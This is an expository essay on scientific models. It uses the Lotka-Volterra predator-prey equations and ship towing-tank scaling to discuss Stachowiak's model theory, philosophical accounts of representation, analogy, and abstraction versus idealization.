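# Scientific models: their properties, their uses, and the limits on prediction and evaluation

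## What a scientific model is

A scientific model is something that people study in place of something else. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn how air will flow round the real one, and climate scientists run a program because they cannot rerun the Earth's atmosphere. The thing a model stands for is called its target. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* have targets such as a gas, an atom, a national economy or a bridge. A target can also be something nobody has made yet. Glinz (2009), for example, counts a construction drawing as a model in *Einführung in die Modelltheorie*, a set of lecture slides for computer science students.

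To learn from a model, someone must first find out how it behaves and then apply the result to the target. Whoever applies the result is the model's user, who is often not the person who built it. For example, a farmer who reads a rain forecast is using a weather model that other people built.

### A worked example: predators and prey

The Lotka–Volterra model describes two animal populations, one of which eats the other. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at it independently in the 1920s. With easy numbers filled in, it consists of two equations:

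x' = x(1 − 0.1y)

y' = y(0.02x − 0.5)

Here x is the number of prey (rabbits, say) and y is the number of predators (foxes). The mark ' means "rate of change", so x' is the number of rabbits the population gains or loses per unit of time, here a year. Since x and y change as the model runs, they are its variables. The four numbers that stay fixed are its parameters, which the modeller sets from outside or estimates from data.

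| Parameter | What it stands for |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | yearly growth rate of the prey when there are no predators (births minus ordinary deaths, per rabbit) |
| 0.1 | yearly rate at which each predator kills prey, per rabbit present |
| 0.02 | yearly rate at which each predator adds new predators, per rabbit present |
| 0.5 | yearly death rate of the predators |

If we multiply out the brackets, both equations contain the product xy. This product represents meetings between the two species, since doubling either population doubles the number of meetings. Meetings remove rabbits at the rate 0.1xy and add foxes at the rate 0.02xy, so it takes five eaten rabbits to make one new fox. The plain product is part of the model's structure, meaning the form of its equations as opposed to the particular numbers in them. Adding a term for rabbits running out of grass would change the structure, but changing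 0.1 to 0.12 would not.

Both populations hold steady when both rates of change are zero. Leaving aside the case where all the animals are dead, this requires 1 − 0.1y = 0 and 0.02x − 0.5 = 0, so the populations balance at x = 25 rabbits and y = 10 foxes. At that point, the rabbits add 25 to their number in a year and lose 0.1 × 25 × 10 = 25 to the foxes, while the foxes gain 0.02 × 25 × 10 = 5 and lose 0.5 × 10 = 5.

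Each of these two numbers comes from the other species' equation. If the rabbits bred twice as fast (2 in place of 1), the balance would still have 25 rabbits, but the number of foxes would rise from 10 to 20. Few people would guess this from reading the assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we learn a model's properties by manipulating it, not just by looking at it.

The equations fix how the populations change but not where they begin, so the user also has to supply starting values. If we start at 25 and 10, nothing ever happens. If we start at 40 rabbits and 10 foxes, the rabbits hold level for an instant while the foxes increase at a rate of 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 a year. With more than 10 foxes about, the rabbits decline. Once there are fewer than 25 rabbits the foxes decline as well, the rabbits recover, and eventually both populations return to exactly 40 and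 10 and go round again. Other starting values generally give a wider or narrower cycle. (Small cycles near the balance point take about 8.9 years, which is 2π divided by the square root of 1 × 0.5.)

The parameter values above are made up. An ecologist studying a real island would have to calibrate the model, which means choosing parameter values that make its output match known data, such as ten years of animal counts. She might be able to measure one or two of the parameters separately, for instance by watching rabbits breed on an island without foxes.

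The equations leave out most of what she knows about animals. The rabbits never run short of food, so without foxes they would multiply by about 2.7 every year forever. The foxes eat only rabbits and never get full. There are no ages, sexes, seasons, diseases or hiding places. Eating rabbits produces new foxes immediately, nothing happens by chance, and the number of foxes can be a fraction, such as 3.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that such models don't accurately describe any actual population, but are a starting point for more realistic ones.

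### Stachowiak's three features

What do the wooden car and the two equations have in common? The German philosopher Herbert Stachowiak gave an answer in *Allgemeine Modelltheorie* ("General Theory of Models", 1973), a book that English-speaking philosophers have almost entirely passed over, as Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, complains while translating its main passages. Stachowiak gave models three principal features:

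- Mapping: a model is always a model of something, with features that correspond to features of its target, and that target may itself be a model.
- Simplification (his word is *Verkürzung*, "shortening"): a model generally takes in only those features of the target that seem relevant to the people who make or use it.
- Pragmatic restriction: a model can replace its target only for particular users, within a particular stretch of time and for particular operations.

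The English names of the three features vary. *The Grammar of FAIR* (2025), a paper about organising scientific data, adopts all three and calls the second "reduction", while *Models and their Foundational Framework* calls it "truncation". The correspondence in the first feature need not be a visual likeness. According to *What is Physics For?* (2026), it is widely accepted that likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for scientific representation.

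These features define what a model is, separately from its uses, such as prediction, explanation and illustration. The definition and the uses are easy to confuse because Stachowiak's third feature is that a model always serves some definite purpose, though he didn't specify which one. A lecturer can use the Lotka–Volterra equations to show students how two populations could cycle without any outside cause, and a game warden can use the same equations to forecast next year's rabbit population. Both are using a model in Stachowiak's sense, even though the equations may work well for teaching and badly for forecasting.

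These features may not amount to a definition. *Models and their Foundational Framework* puts "defines" in quotation marks when describing Stachowiak's work, and holds that nobody had yet developed a general theory of models. The features are also so broad that Stachowiak himself counted Ranke's history of the world and a novel by Hölderlin as models, different only in degree from an exact scientific theory. So the features can tell us what makes something a model, but it needs something more to be a scientific one.

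Podnieks has the opposite worry, that the first two features suit only targets we can observe in full and then simplify. Physicists had to invent the hidden parts of the planetary model of the atom; they didn't arrive at it by looking at an atom and leaving things out. This seems right about how people build such models, but it is less clear that the point damages the definition, since an atom presumably has features that the planetary model lacks, whether or not anyone could list them at the time.

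*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines a model quite differently, as mainly a set of assumptions and the results that follow logically from them. The assumptions include the starting values, the approximations and even the models of the measuring instruments. Under this definition, our equations starting with 40 rabbits and the same equations starting with 30 are two models, and "the Lotka–Volterra model" is the name of a family of models. Most scientists would call the two rabbit examples one model run twice. The narrower definition is still useful, because any of those assumptions could be the cause of a wrong result.

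### Logicians' models, theories and AI models

Logicians use the word differently, to mean a collection of objects, with relations among them, that makes a given set of sentences true. Take the sentences "nothing comes before itself" and "if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c". The whole numbers in their usual order make both sentences true, so they are a model of them, and so are the people in a queue. (Logicians call such a collection a "structure", which is unrelated to the form of a model's equations.) Podnieks, following Stachowiak, prefers to call these models interpretations, because nobody studies the queue as a replacement for the two sentences.

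One thing can be a model in both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Newton's model of planetary motion, in which two perfectly uniform spheres attract each other in otherwise empty space. The spheres make the axioms of Newton's mechanics true and also represent the sun and the earth.

A theory is generally broader than a model. Newton's equation of motion relates force to acceleration for any body. To get a model of a pendulum from it, a modeler has to specify the forces acting on the pendulum and how its mass is distributed. Some models don't come from a theory. The Lotka–Volterra model was built from common-sense assumptions about predators and prey and the mathematics of differential equations, without a theory of population growth. Philosophers also disagree about how to distinguish models from theories. On the semantic view, a theory is a family of models,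 and Stachowiak called all of Newton's particle mechanics a model.

An "AI model" is a program whose parameters are set by training. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) treats the machine-learning models that scientists use as curves fitted to data, not very different in nature from older statistical models. Its simple example is a straight line relating a person's age to their risk of cancer. That line is easy to draw, but a deep-learning model typically uses so many features that it can't be drawn in a form people can understand.

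In the vocabulary above, training is calibration on a very large scale. The engineers who train a large neural network do not normally say what each parameter stands for in the world, as we can for the 0.5 in the fox equation, which stands for a death rate. Whether the trained network is also a scientific model depends on how people use it. A network that meteorologists run in place of the atmosphere is a scientific model. A chatbot is not one for a person who uses it to draft letters, because that person is not using it to stand in for anything, although it could be the target of someone else's model.

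People also say that trained models "predict", which can be misleading. Philosophers distinguish predicting evidence from accommodating it, where accommodation means succeeding on evidence that was used to build the theory. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that whether a trained model predicts or accommodates depends on how the patterns in a new input relate to the patterns for which training selected the model, and that most successful outputs are much closer to accommodation.

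### What kind of thing is a model?

Scientists use very different things as models. Some are physical objects, such as Watson and Crick's metal model of DNA, a hydraulic machine that Phillips and Newlyn built to represent an economy, and the fruit flies in a genetics laboratory. Others are equations, or programs that trace the formation of a galaxy step by step. Still others are imaginary systems, like a pendulum without friction. Some philosophers, including Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, conclude that anything can be a model and that the question of what kind of thing models are has no meaningful answer. Gabriele Contessa replied that this doesn't follow. Even if there are many kinds of models, we can ask about each kind, and a model's kind may affect how it represents or explains.

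Unlike with physical models, it is hard to say what the Lotka–Volterra model is. Identifying it with its pair of equations creates two problems. If we count rabbits in tens and write X for the number of tens, the second equation becomes y' = y(0.2X − 0.5). This is a different equation, but it would be odd to call it a different model. Ecologists also talk about the foxes "in the model" eating and dying, which equations don't do.

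Perhaps the model is the pair of imaginary populations that the equations describe. On this "fiction view", model foxes are the same kind of thing as Sherlock Holmes. Critics object that calling a model a fiction amounts to calling it false, which is unfair when the model gets much right. Defenders answer that a work is fiction because it invites us to imagine something, and that it need not be false (*War and Peace* contains many truths about Napoleon's campaign in Russia). Defenders disagree about whether imaginary foxes are anything at all. Some say that talk of them is only a figure of speech. Others hold that the modeller creates an abstract object, as a novelist creates a character.

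Arnon Levy and Adam Toon drop the middle item, leaving only the description and the real animals. On their view, the equations are instructions to imagine the real foxes as never full and the real rabbits as never hungry. This view is simpler, but it does not easily account for models that have no target, such as the four-sex populations that some biologists have studied on paper. Another position, which goes back to Patrick Suppes, identifies models with structures in the logician's sense. *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics* (2026) defines a model in physics as a mind-dependent representation in abstract symbols, which covers our two equations but not the wooden car.

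None of these positions has become the consensus. An ecologist can calculate the balance point without choosing between them, but she cannot use it until she specifies which real things the 25 and the 10 are meant to count.

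## How a model stands for the thing it models

When the ecologist says that 25 is the number of rabbits on her island and 10 is the number of foxes, she gives a mapping, the first of Stachowiak's three features. Stachowiak called the thing being modelled the "original". In *Grundlagen und Methoden für Interpretation und Konstruktion von Informationssystemmodellen*, a dissertation on modelling business information systems, Schlitt (2003) quotes him as saying that an original can be anything a person or a machine can experience or produce.

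Glinz (2009) describes the mapping in *Informatik II* as assigning the individuals and attributes of the original to those of the model. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the individuals are the two populations, and the attributes include their sizes and the foxes' death rate.

Only some attributes on either side have a partner. The University of Leeds' *Model vs. Original Attributes*, a short teaching page based on Stachowiak, calls the leftover attributes of the original "omitted" and those of the model "abundant". The rabbits' ages are omitted, and fractions of a fox are abundant. Schlitt adds that modellers can also give an attribute a new meaning as they carry it over. (Map-makers do this when they show height above sea level as a shade of brown.)

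The original may itself be a model, so models can form chains. Glinz's slides show a crane, two different models of the crane, and a model of one of those models. Stachowiak thought such chains were normal. On his account, the ecologist first forms a picture of the island from what she sees, then develops more abstract ideas from the picture, and finally writes equations. Strictly speaking, the equations are a model of her ideas, so they could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the island.

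A chain of models can also avoid Podnieks's worry about targets nobody can fully observe. He allows that the builders of a mechanical display model of a uranium-235 atom may have worked from a mathematical model of the atom. In that case the mathematical model is the original, and the builders know all of its attributes.

Even a complete list of which parts of a model correspond to which parts of the original doesn't tell a user how to apply a number from the model to the original. Stachowiak wrote only that findings carry over to the original if certain "transference criteria" hold. Engineers have worked out these criteria for ships.

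### A ship in a towing tank

*Scientific Representation* (Nguyen and Frigg, 2022) begins with an ocean liner, the *SS Monterey*, whose owners think it is too slow. A shipbuilder has to find out how powerful its new engine must be. A wrong guess could be expensive, so he tows a small copy of the hull along a tank of water and measures the resistance.

Suppose the ship is 150 m long and has to sail at 10 m/s, and the model is 1:100, which makes it 1.5 m long. The builder should tow the model at 1 m/s to produce a hundredth-size copy of the ship's wave pattern. A hull makes waves as it moves, and gravity flattens them, so the shape of the pattern depends on the Froude number, v/√(gL), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and L is the length. For the ship this is 10/√(9.8 × 150), or about 0.26, and the model's Froude number must be the same. The model is 100 times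 shorter, so √L is 10 times smaller, and the speed has to be 10 times smaller as well.

The next step is to convert the force. The pressure of the water on the hull grows with the square of the speed, a factor of 10² = 100, and the area it presses on grows with the square of the length, a factor of 100² = 10,000. The ship's wave resistance is therefore a million times the model's. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* gives the equivalent rule that resistances of this kind grow as the cube of the length, and 100³ is a million.

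Water also rubs against the hull, and this friction depends on a different number, the Reynolds number vL/ν, where ν is the viscosity of water divided by its density, roughly 0.000001 m²/s. The Reynolds number is 1.5 billion for the ship and 1.5 million for the model, so the model's is a thousand times too small. The builder could correct this only by towing the model at 1,000 m/s, about three times the speed of sound in air, but then the Froude number would no longer match, so no speed in ordinary water matches both numbers.

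Engineers get round this by matching the Froude number and calculating the friction separately. Towing tanks commonly calculate the friction coefficient as 0.075/(log₁₀ Re − 2)², where Re is the Reynolds number. This gives about 0.0043 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship, so friction grows by a factor of about 340,000 from the model to the ship, instead of a million.

Suppose the builder measures a total resistance of 1.5 newtons (N) on the model, and the formula puts the model's friction at 1.0 N. He attributes the remaining 0.5 N to waves and scales up each part by its own factor:

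| Resistance | Model at 1 m/s | Factor | Ship at 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction (calculated) | 1.0 N | 340,000 | 340,000 N |
| Waves (the remainder) | 0.5 N | 1,000,000 | 500,000 N |
| Total | 1.5 N | | 840,000 N |

If he had multiplied the whole 1.5 N by a million, he would have ordered an engine nearly 80% too powerful. Multiplying it by the scale factor of 100 would have given 150 N, roughly the weight of a heavy suitcase, as the force needed to push an ocean liner at 10 m/s.

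The method comes from the English engineer William Froude. He towed models 3, 6 and 12 feet long on the River Dart, according to RINA's *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics*, but wind and waves spoiled his results, so he later moved to a purpose-built indoor tank. To check his method, he had a full-sized naval vessel, the *Greyhound*, towed, and Scientific American reports that her resistance agreed very closely with his estimate from a small model. The modern standard procedure still rests on old assumptions that may add uncertainty, according to IMarEST's *1888 paddle steamer, Lucy Ashton, brought back to life*. Checking it against a real ship is difficult, partly because a tug disturbs the waves around the ship it is towing.

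The model ship and the real ship both have a length, a speed and a resistance, so it is easy to match each property of the model to one of the ship. The only difficult part is the rule for converting the model's values into the ship's.

### What makes one thing represent another?

None of this explains why the little hull is a model of the *Monterey* at all. Nguyen and Frigg separate this question from how accurate the model is. A builder who didn't know the ship's shape might tow an empty barrel instead of a proper hull, and the barrel would still represent the ship, but very badly.

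The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets several conditions for an account of how models represent their targets. The account should explain how people can reason from the model to the target. It should treat representation as one-directional, since a model hull represents a ship but not the reverse. It should also allow for inaccurate models and explain how a model can have no target.

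A model may represent its target simply because somebody says it does. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, who think that anything can be a model, hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if a diner stipulates that it does. But the diner can't learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. If she adds that the pepper mill is Mozambique, she could infer from their positions that Madagascar lies to the east, but then she is also relying on a mapping between positions on the table and positions in the world. Callender and Cohen reply that usefulness is a separate, practical matter. They may be right, but their reply doesn't explain the shipbuilder's success.

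Many philosophers who identify models with structures in the logician's sense have tried to explain how a model stands for its target by appealing to shared structure. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair off their objects one to one so that a relation holds among objects in the first exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners in the second. For instance, three people in a queue are isomorphic to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 if we number them from the front, because one person stands ahead of another exactly when her number is smaller. This account makes it easy to see why mathematics is useful in science, because whatever we prove about one structure also holds for the other.

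Isomorphism has problems as a full account of representation. It is symmetric, so the ship would also represent the hull. It also gives a model too many targets. A swinging pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain kind of electric circuit, but a physicist's model of a pendulum isn't automatically a model of every such circuit. Riemann and other mathematicians studied curved geometries long before Einstein used them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Riemann would have discovered general relativity if sharing a structure were enough for representation.

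Inaccurate models are a problem too. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a stunt planner who wants a car to jump across a half-open drawbridge. He models the car as a sphere that leaves one slope and lands on another in a vacuum, and works out that it needs a speed of at least

v = √(gl(1 − cos α)/sin 2α)

where l is the length of the bridge and α is the angle of its two arms. For a 60 m bridge at 30°, this comes to about 9.5 m/s. If he mismeasures the angle as 15°, he gets 6.3 m/s and the car ends up in the river. He had a wrong model of the bridge. But if representing requires a perfect match of structure, he had no model of the bridge at all.

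Defenders of the structural view have proposed looser mappings, which preserve only some relations or run in only one direction. These help with the problem of symmetry, but everything still maps onto itself, and few things represent themselves. It is also unclear where to find the target's structure, since an island with rabbits on it isn't a mathematical object. Patrick Suppes suggested that the model matches a structured set of data, such as yearly rabbit counts. The ecologist could object that she wanted a model of the rabbits, not of her data. Bas van Fraassen answers that, for someone using the model, there is no practical difference between the two.

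Similarity is a looser relation, and it has most of the same problems. If A is similar to B, then B is similar to A, and without some restriction, any two things are similar in some way. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw him, so the trail doesn't represent him, no matter how closely it resembles him.

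Ronald Giere replied that a scientist uses a model to represent a target by proposing a hypothesis that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees, for some purpose. The representation runs from hull to ship because the scientist uses the hull to find out about the ship. Misrepresentation is possible because the hypothesis may be false. Structuralists can give the same reply, with the scientist proposing an isomorphism instead. On both accounts, however, the user makes the model represent its target, and similarity or shared structure determines only how accurate the model is.

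A measure of accuracy can still be useful. Michael Weisberg's version divides the total weight of the features that the model and target share by the total weight of all their features, shared and unshared. The user chooses the weights. Suppose our shipbuilder gives a total weight of 6 to the shared features (mainly the shape of the hull), 1 to what only the model has and 4 to what only the ship has, such as cabins. He counts the target's extra features at half weight because he left them out on purpose. The model then scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67 as a likeness of the ship. If we swap the roles, the ship scores 6/(6 + 4 + 0.5) = 0.57 as a likeness of the model. So similarity doesn't have to be symmetric, although anything compared with itself scores 1.

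Wendy Parker objects that this method has trouble with features that are close but not identical, like two slightly different reds. It is also unclear how a mathematical model, which has no location or weight, could share physical features with a fox.

The ship example is harder to explain by similarity. The friction coefficients of the model and the ship differ by a factor of three, and the builder gets a good estimate because he knows how they differ. Nguyen and Frigg conclude that resemblance can't fully explain even a model's accuracy, since scientists often reason successfully from a mismatch between a model and its target.

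### Inferences and keys

Mauricio Suárez starts from what people do with models. He proposes two conditions that anything must meet to represent a target. First, its "representational force" must point to the target, which roughly means that it directs a competent user's attention there. Second, it must let such a user draw specific inferences about the target. He doesn't claim that meeting both conditions is sufficient.

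This account does well on the standard tests. The force points only from the model to its target, and the inferences may be false, so a bad model is still a model. Gabriele Contessa made the usual complaint, that the account leaves it mysterious where the inferences come from. Suárez answers that there is nothing deeper to find, and compares his view to deflationary theories of truth, on which truth has no hidden nature. There is plainly more to say about the hull, and the table above gives most of it, though he may be right that no single explanation covers hulls, equations and fruit flies.

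In Contessa's proposal, the user adopts an interpretation that pairs each relevant object, property and relation in the model with one in the target. This is close to Stachowiak's mapping. On a strict reading, the proposal has trouble with models that include things the target lacks, because those things have nothing to pair with.

Frigg and Nguyen's account, called DEKI, makes the translation rule a part of representation. The name stands for its four conditions, which are easy to follow with the ship:

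- Denotation: the model refers to the target. The builder uses the hull to stand for the *Monterey*.
- Exemplification: the model has certain properties and draws attention to them. A paint sample exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape, although it has both. The hull exemplifies a resistance of 1.5 N at 1 m/s.
- Keying-up: a key converts the exemplified properties into properties that the target might have. For the ship, the key is Froude's method, which turns 1.5 N at 1 m/s into 840,000 N at 10 m/s.
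- Imputation: the user ascribes at least one of the converted properties to the target.

The key is separate from the interpretation that makes an object a model. Phillips and Newlyn built a hydraulic machine, and interpreting each litre of its water as a certain amount of money turns the pipes and tanks into a model economy. An economist then needs a key to get from the model economy to a real one, and the amounts may not be the same in both.

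A key also explains how a model with deliberate distortions can be informative. The stunt planner knows that real cars meet air resistance, so he can use a key that turns 9.5 m/s into "drive a good deal faster than 9.5 m/s", instead of taking the figure as the speed at which the car will just make it. Under a plain similarity account, the missing air counts only as a defect.

Jared Millson and Mark Risjord argue that DEKI can't separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. A builder who uses the key "multiply everything by a million" still meets all four of its conditions. With Kareem Khalifa, they propose that a model represents its target only if it supports scientifically justified answers to questions about the target. That seems too strict, because it appears to rule out the barrel. It is probably better to count the barrel and the bad key as cases of misrepresentation and to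 leave the choice of key to the relevant science. Nguyen and Frigg call their account "skeletal" because someone has to fill in the conditions for each case. Here, the builder has to use fluid mechanics to choose the key.

### Models without targets

Some models are of things that don't exist. Shipyards design ships they never build. Biologists model populations with four sexes, and particle physicists learn mathematical techniques by studying particles that don't exist. Nineteenth-century physicists made models of the ether, a substance they thought carried light, but the ether turned out not to exist.

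A model can't be similar or isomorphic to something that doesn't exist. Giere's appeal to the user doesn't help, since a scientist can't straightforwardly propose that her model resembles the ether in some respect if there is no ether. Arnon Levy holds that a supposed model without a target isn't a model. His position is consistent, but scientists still build such things and call them models. Adam Toon says that with these models we are meant to imagine things about a fictional character, which brings back the imaginary objects he wanted to avoid.

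Frigg and Nguyen borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A painting of a unicorn is a unicorn-representation, meaning it belongs to a certain category of pictures, but it isn't a representation of any unicorn. Likewise, a model of an unbuilt bridge is a bridge-representation. It can exemplify stability, and engineers can learn about it, although it doesn't denote anything.

Stachowiak insisted that models are always models of something, but he defined an original so broadly that his account covers most of these cases. A planned ship counts as an original because people could produce it. The original of an ether model could be the physicists' idea of the ether, since an idea can be a model and a model can be an original. This broad definition keeps the mapping feature but makes it easy to satisfy.

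A key is also more necessary in some of these examples than in others. The designer of an unbuilt ship wants to know what resistance the ship would meet, so he needs a key as much as the builder working on the *Monterey* does. A biologist who only wants to see how a four-sex population would develop can study the model without one.

### Hesse's three analogies

Researchers, unlike the users described so far, often don't know which features of a model to carry over to the thing it models. The philosopher Mary Hesse (1963) dealt with this by sorting analogies into three kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the model of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls.

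The positive analogy consists of the properties that the two things share, such as mass, which billiard balls and gas molecules both have. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as colour, which billiard balls have and gas molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody has yet been able to put in either group, such as the cross-section that molecules present to each other in a collision, which may or may not be the same as it would be for billiard balls.

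Each property in the neutral analogy raises a question about the target that scientists might not have asked without the model. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell calculated that a gas made of colliding balls would have the same viscosity whether it was thin or dense. This surprised him, and nobody knew whether it was true of real gases. He later measured their viscosity and found that it was true over a wide range of pressures, so the property moved from the neutral analogy to the positive one.

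A property in the neutral analogy can also turn out not to be shared. Sound and light are analogous in several respects: echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. Sound also needs a medium to travel through. Physicists did not know whether light does too, so this property was part of the neutral analogy and gave them a reason to look for the ether. The search was reasonable, but light turned out not to need a medium, so the property belongs to the negative analogy.

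Hesse thought that a strong analogy could count as evidence before anyone had done the experiment if it was a "material" analogy, based on shared or similar properties. She contrasted this with a "formal" analogy, like that between the pendulum and the circuit, which share only an equation. Paul Bartha disagrees, arguing that the analogy is already part of what scientists know when they judge how likely a hypothesis is, so observing it can't make the hypothesis more probable. In his view, an analogy can only show that a hypothesis is plausible enough to be worth testing.

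## What models leave out and what they distort

Modellers choose many of the differences between a model and its target. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, explained why biologists have to simplify. A one-to-one copy of a group of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time couldn't have solved the equations, and a solution would have been a mass of products and quotients that meant nothing to anyone. Faster computers have since made the equations easier to solve, but they haven't made the parameters much easier to measure or the solutions much easier to understand.

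### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Abstraction means omitting a feature of the target without implying anything false about it, while idealization means deliberately giving the target a feature it doesn't have. The Lotka–Volterra equations for foxes and rabbits involve both. They leave out the colour of the rabbits' fur, which is an abstraction because the equations would be the same for brown rabbits and white ones. They also leave out grass, which is an idealization because the rabbits in the model have an endless supply of food and would multiply forever without foxes.

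The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this way of distinguishing abstraction from idealization to Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Nancy Cartwright, Uskali Mäki and others use "abstraction" more loosely, so that it can include leaving out something that affects the result. The stricter usage is more helpful for finding the cause of a wrong result, because the search can start with the idealizations. Many models contain both abstractions and idealizations. For example, the usual model of the planets ignores everything about them except how they move, and treats them as perfect spheres.

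Modellers can also lump several features together. The 0.5 in the fox equation covers deaths from cold, disease and old age, and nobody can work out from the total how many foxes died of each. Levins gives the example of "uncertainty" in an animal's environment, which can come from changing weather, patchy habitat or scarce food. A model that contains only the uncertainty is simpler and applies more widely, but a biologist can't use it to find out which of the three is the source.

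Adding detail can make a model less accurate. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, considers a model in which plants need "nutrients", which is vague but true. If a modeller replaces the word with zinc and magnesium, which plants do need, the model becomes more specific but implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter. That is a serious distortion, whereas leaving them unnamed was harmless when the model referred only to "nutrients".

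Some features belong only to the model, like the fractions of a fox in a population model. On a map, the colour of a country is arbitrary, and a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. Everyone knows not to look for these fibres in the landscape, but Levins worried that users of a mathematical model often can't tell which of its results are about the animals and which come only from the model.

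### Approximation

An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes it from an idealization, which brings in a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a pendulum on a wall. If we say that it takes roughly two seconds to swing back and forth, we are approximating. If we reason about it by supposing that the bob is a single point and the string has no mass, we are using an idealization, because we are now describing a different pendulum. (For small swings, an ideal pendulum 1 m long takes 2π√(1/9.8), or 2.007 seconds.)

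Norton's own example is a body falling through air that resists it slightly. Its speed v changes at the rate

v' = g − kv

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. If the body starts from rest, its speed after t seconds is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When kt is small, the first term is nearly the whole answer, so v = gt is a good approximation. We turn it into an idealization by imagining a second body that falls in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true. With k = 0.1 per second, the real body is falling at 9.3 m/s after one second, and the formula gives 9.8, which is 5% too high. After ten seconds the real speed is 62 m/s and the formula gives 98, which is 58% too high.

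An approximation doesn't always have an imaginary system that it describes exactly. Biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria with a smooth exponential curve, although the number of bacteria must be whole. The fractional error shrinks as the colony grows, but the curve doesn't give an exact description of an infinitely large colony, because the equation then reduces to infinity equals infinity.

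### Three reasons to idealize

Philosophers have justified idealization in very different ways. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts these justifications by distinguishing three practices, and *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014) defends the same division.

Galilean idealization means distorting a system to make it easier to handle. Galileo couldn't calculate the effect of air on a falling ball, so he first worked out how the ball would fall without air. Ernan McMullin, who named this kind of idealization after him, expected scientists to correct the distortions as their methods improved, for instance by adding a term for air resistance.

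In minimalist idealization, the modeller includes only the factors that make the main difference to what she is studying. She may be able to include more, but a model with only the main causes can explain the result better. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market is a rough example. It explains why used cars are so much cheaper than new ones entirely by sellers knowing more about their cars than buyers do. Adding rust and changing fashions would make the model more complete but might hide Akerlof's point.

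In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several models that distort the target in incompatible ways, without expecting to merge them into one. This is justified because no single model can do everything they want.

The same distortion can be Galilean for one modeller and minimalist for another. An ecologist may leave out the grass because she can't solve the equations with it, or because she thinks it has little to do with why the populations cycle. She should put it back when she gets a better computer, but only in the first case. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley objects that Weisberg's minimalist category is too minimal, and that his multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run a group of models together.

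### When the ideal case is a guide to the real one

Ronald Laymon proposed a condition for applying a result about an ideal case, such as a vacuum, to a real one, such as air. A scientist can do so if the behaviour gets closer and closer to the ideal behaviour as successive refinements bring the real situation closer to the ideal one. The falling body meets this condition. After one second it is moving at 9.33 m/s if k is 0.1, at 9.75 m/s if k is 0.01 and at 9.8 m/s in a vacuum.

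This condition can fail. Suppose the island has enough grass for K rabbits and no more. The rabbit equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x/K − 0.1y)

and the fox equation stays the same. The original model is the ideal case in which K is infinite, and its cycles go on forever. With any finite K, the cycles slowly die out and both populations settle at a balance. If K is 1,000, a small cycle shrinks by half about every 55 years, and if K is 10,000, it takes about 550 years. More grass slows this down but never stops it.

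A limit like this is called singular because the system at the limit does something that the systems approaching it never do. It causes trouble only for some questions. If there is plenty of grass, a game warden can safely ignore it when predicting the next five years, but a biologist who wants to know whether the cycles last has to include it, however much there is.

Norton gives the example of a sphere of radius 1 stretched into a capsule, a cylinder with a rounded cap at each end. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If the sphere is instead stretched into a longer and longer ellipsoid, it also becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ratios differ because an ellipsoid of any finite length tapers along its whole length, while the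 infinite cylinder doesn't taper. So 2.36 is an excellent approximation of the ratio for a very long ellipsoid, but the infinite cylinder is a poor idealization of that ellipsoid. Norton advises checking what the limiting system is actually like before relying on it.

### Idealizations that seem impossible to remove

Physicists encounter singular limits when they explain boiling and other phase transitions. Statistical mechanics derives the properties of water from the behaviour of its molecules. It defines a phase transition as a sudden jump in these properties, but the derived properties change smoothly with temperature for any finite number of molecules. The jump appears only when the number of molecules is infinite, although the water that boils in a kettle contains a finite number.

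McMullin held that scientists can in principle replace the idealizations in a model as they learn more. Michael Strevens also defends idealizations, but on the grounds that the false parts of a good explanatory model concern only things that make no difference to the result. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, by Collin Rice, describes how this is meant to work in biology. A model that explains a trait by natural selection may ignore migration and still give a good explanation if adding migration would hardly change its predictions.

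Rice and Robert Batterman argue that some idealizations fit neither account, because they can't be removed without taking the whole model apart and aren't confined to things that don't matter. Batterman's main example is the infinite number of molecules. In a joint paper in 2014, they argued that an extremely simple model can explain how a real fluid behaves even if it has no relevant features in common with the fluid. They think it can do this because both belong to the same "universality class", a group of systems that differ greatly in detail but behave alike on a large scale. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger doubt that such an explanation can work without some common features.

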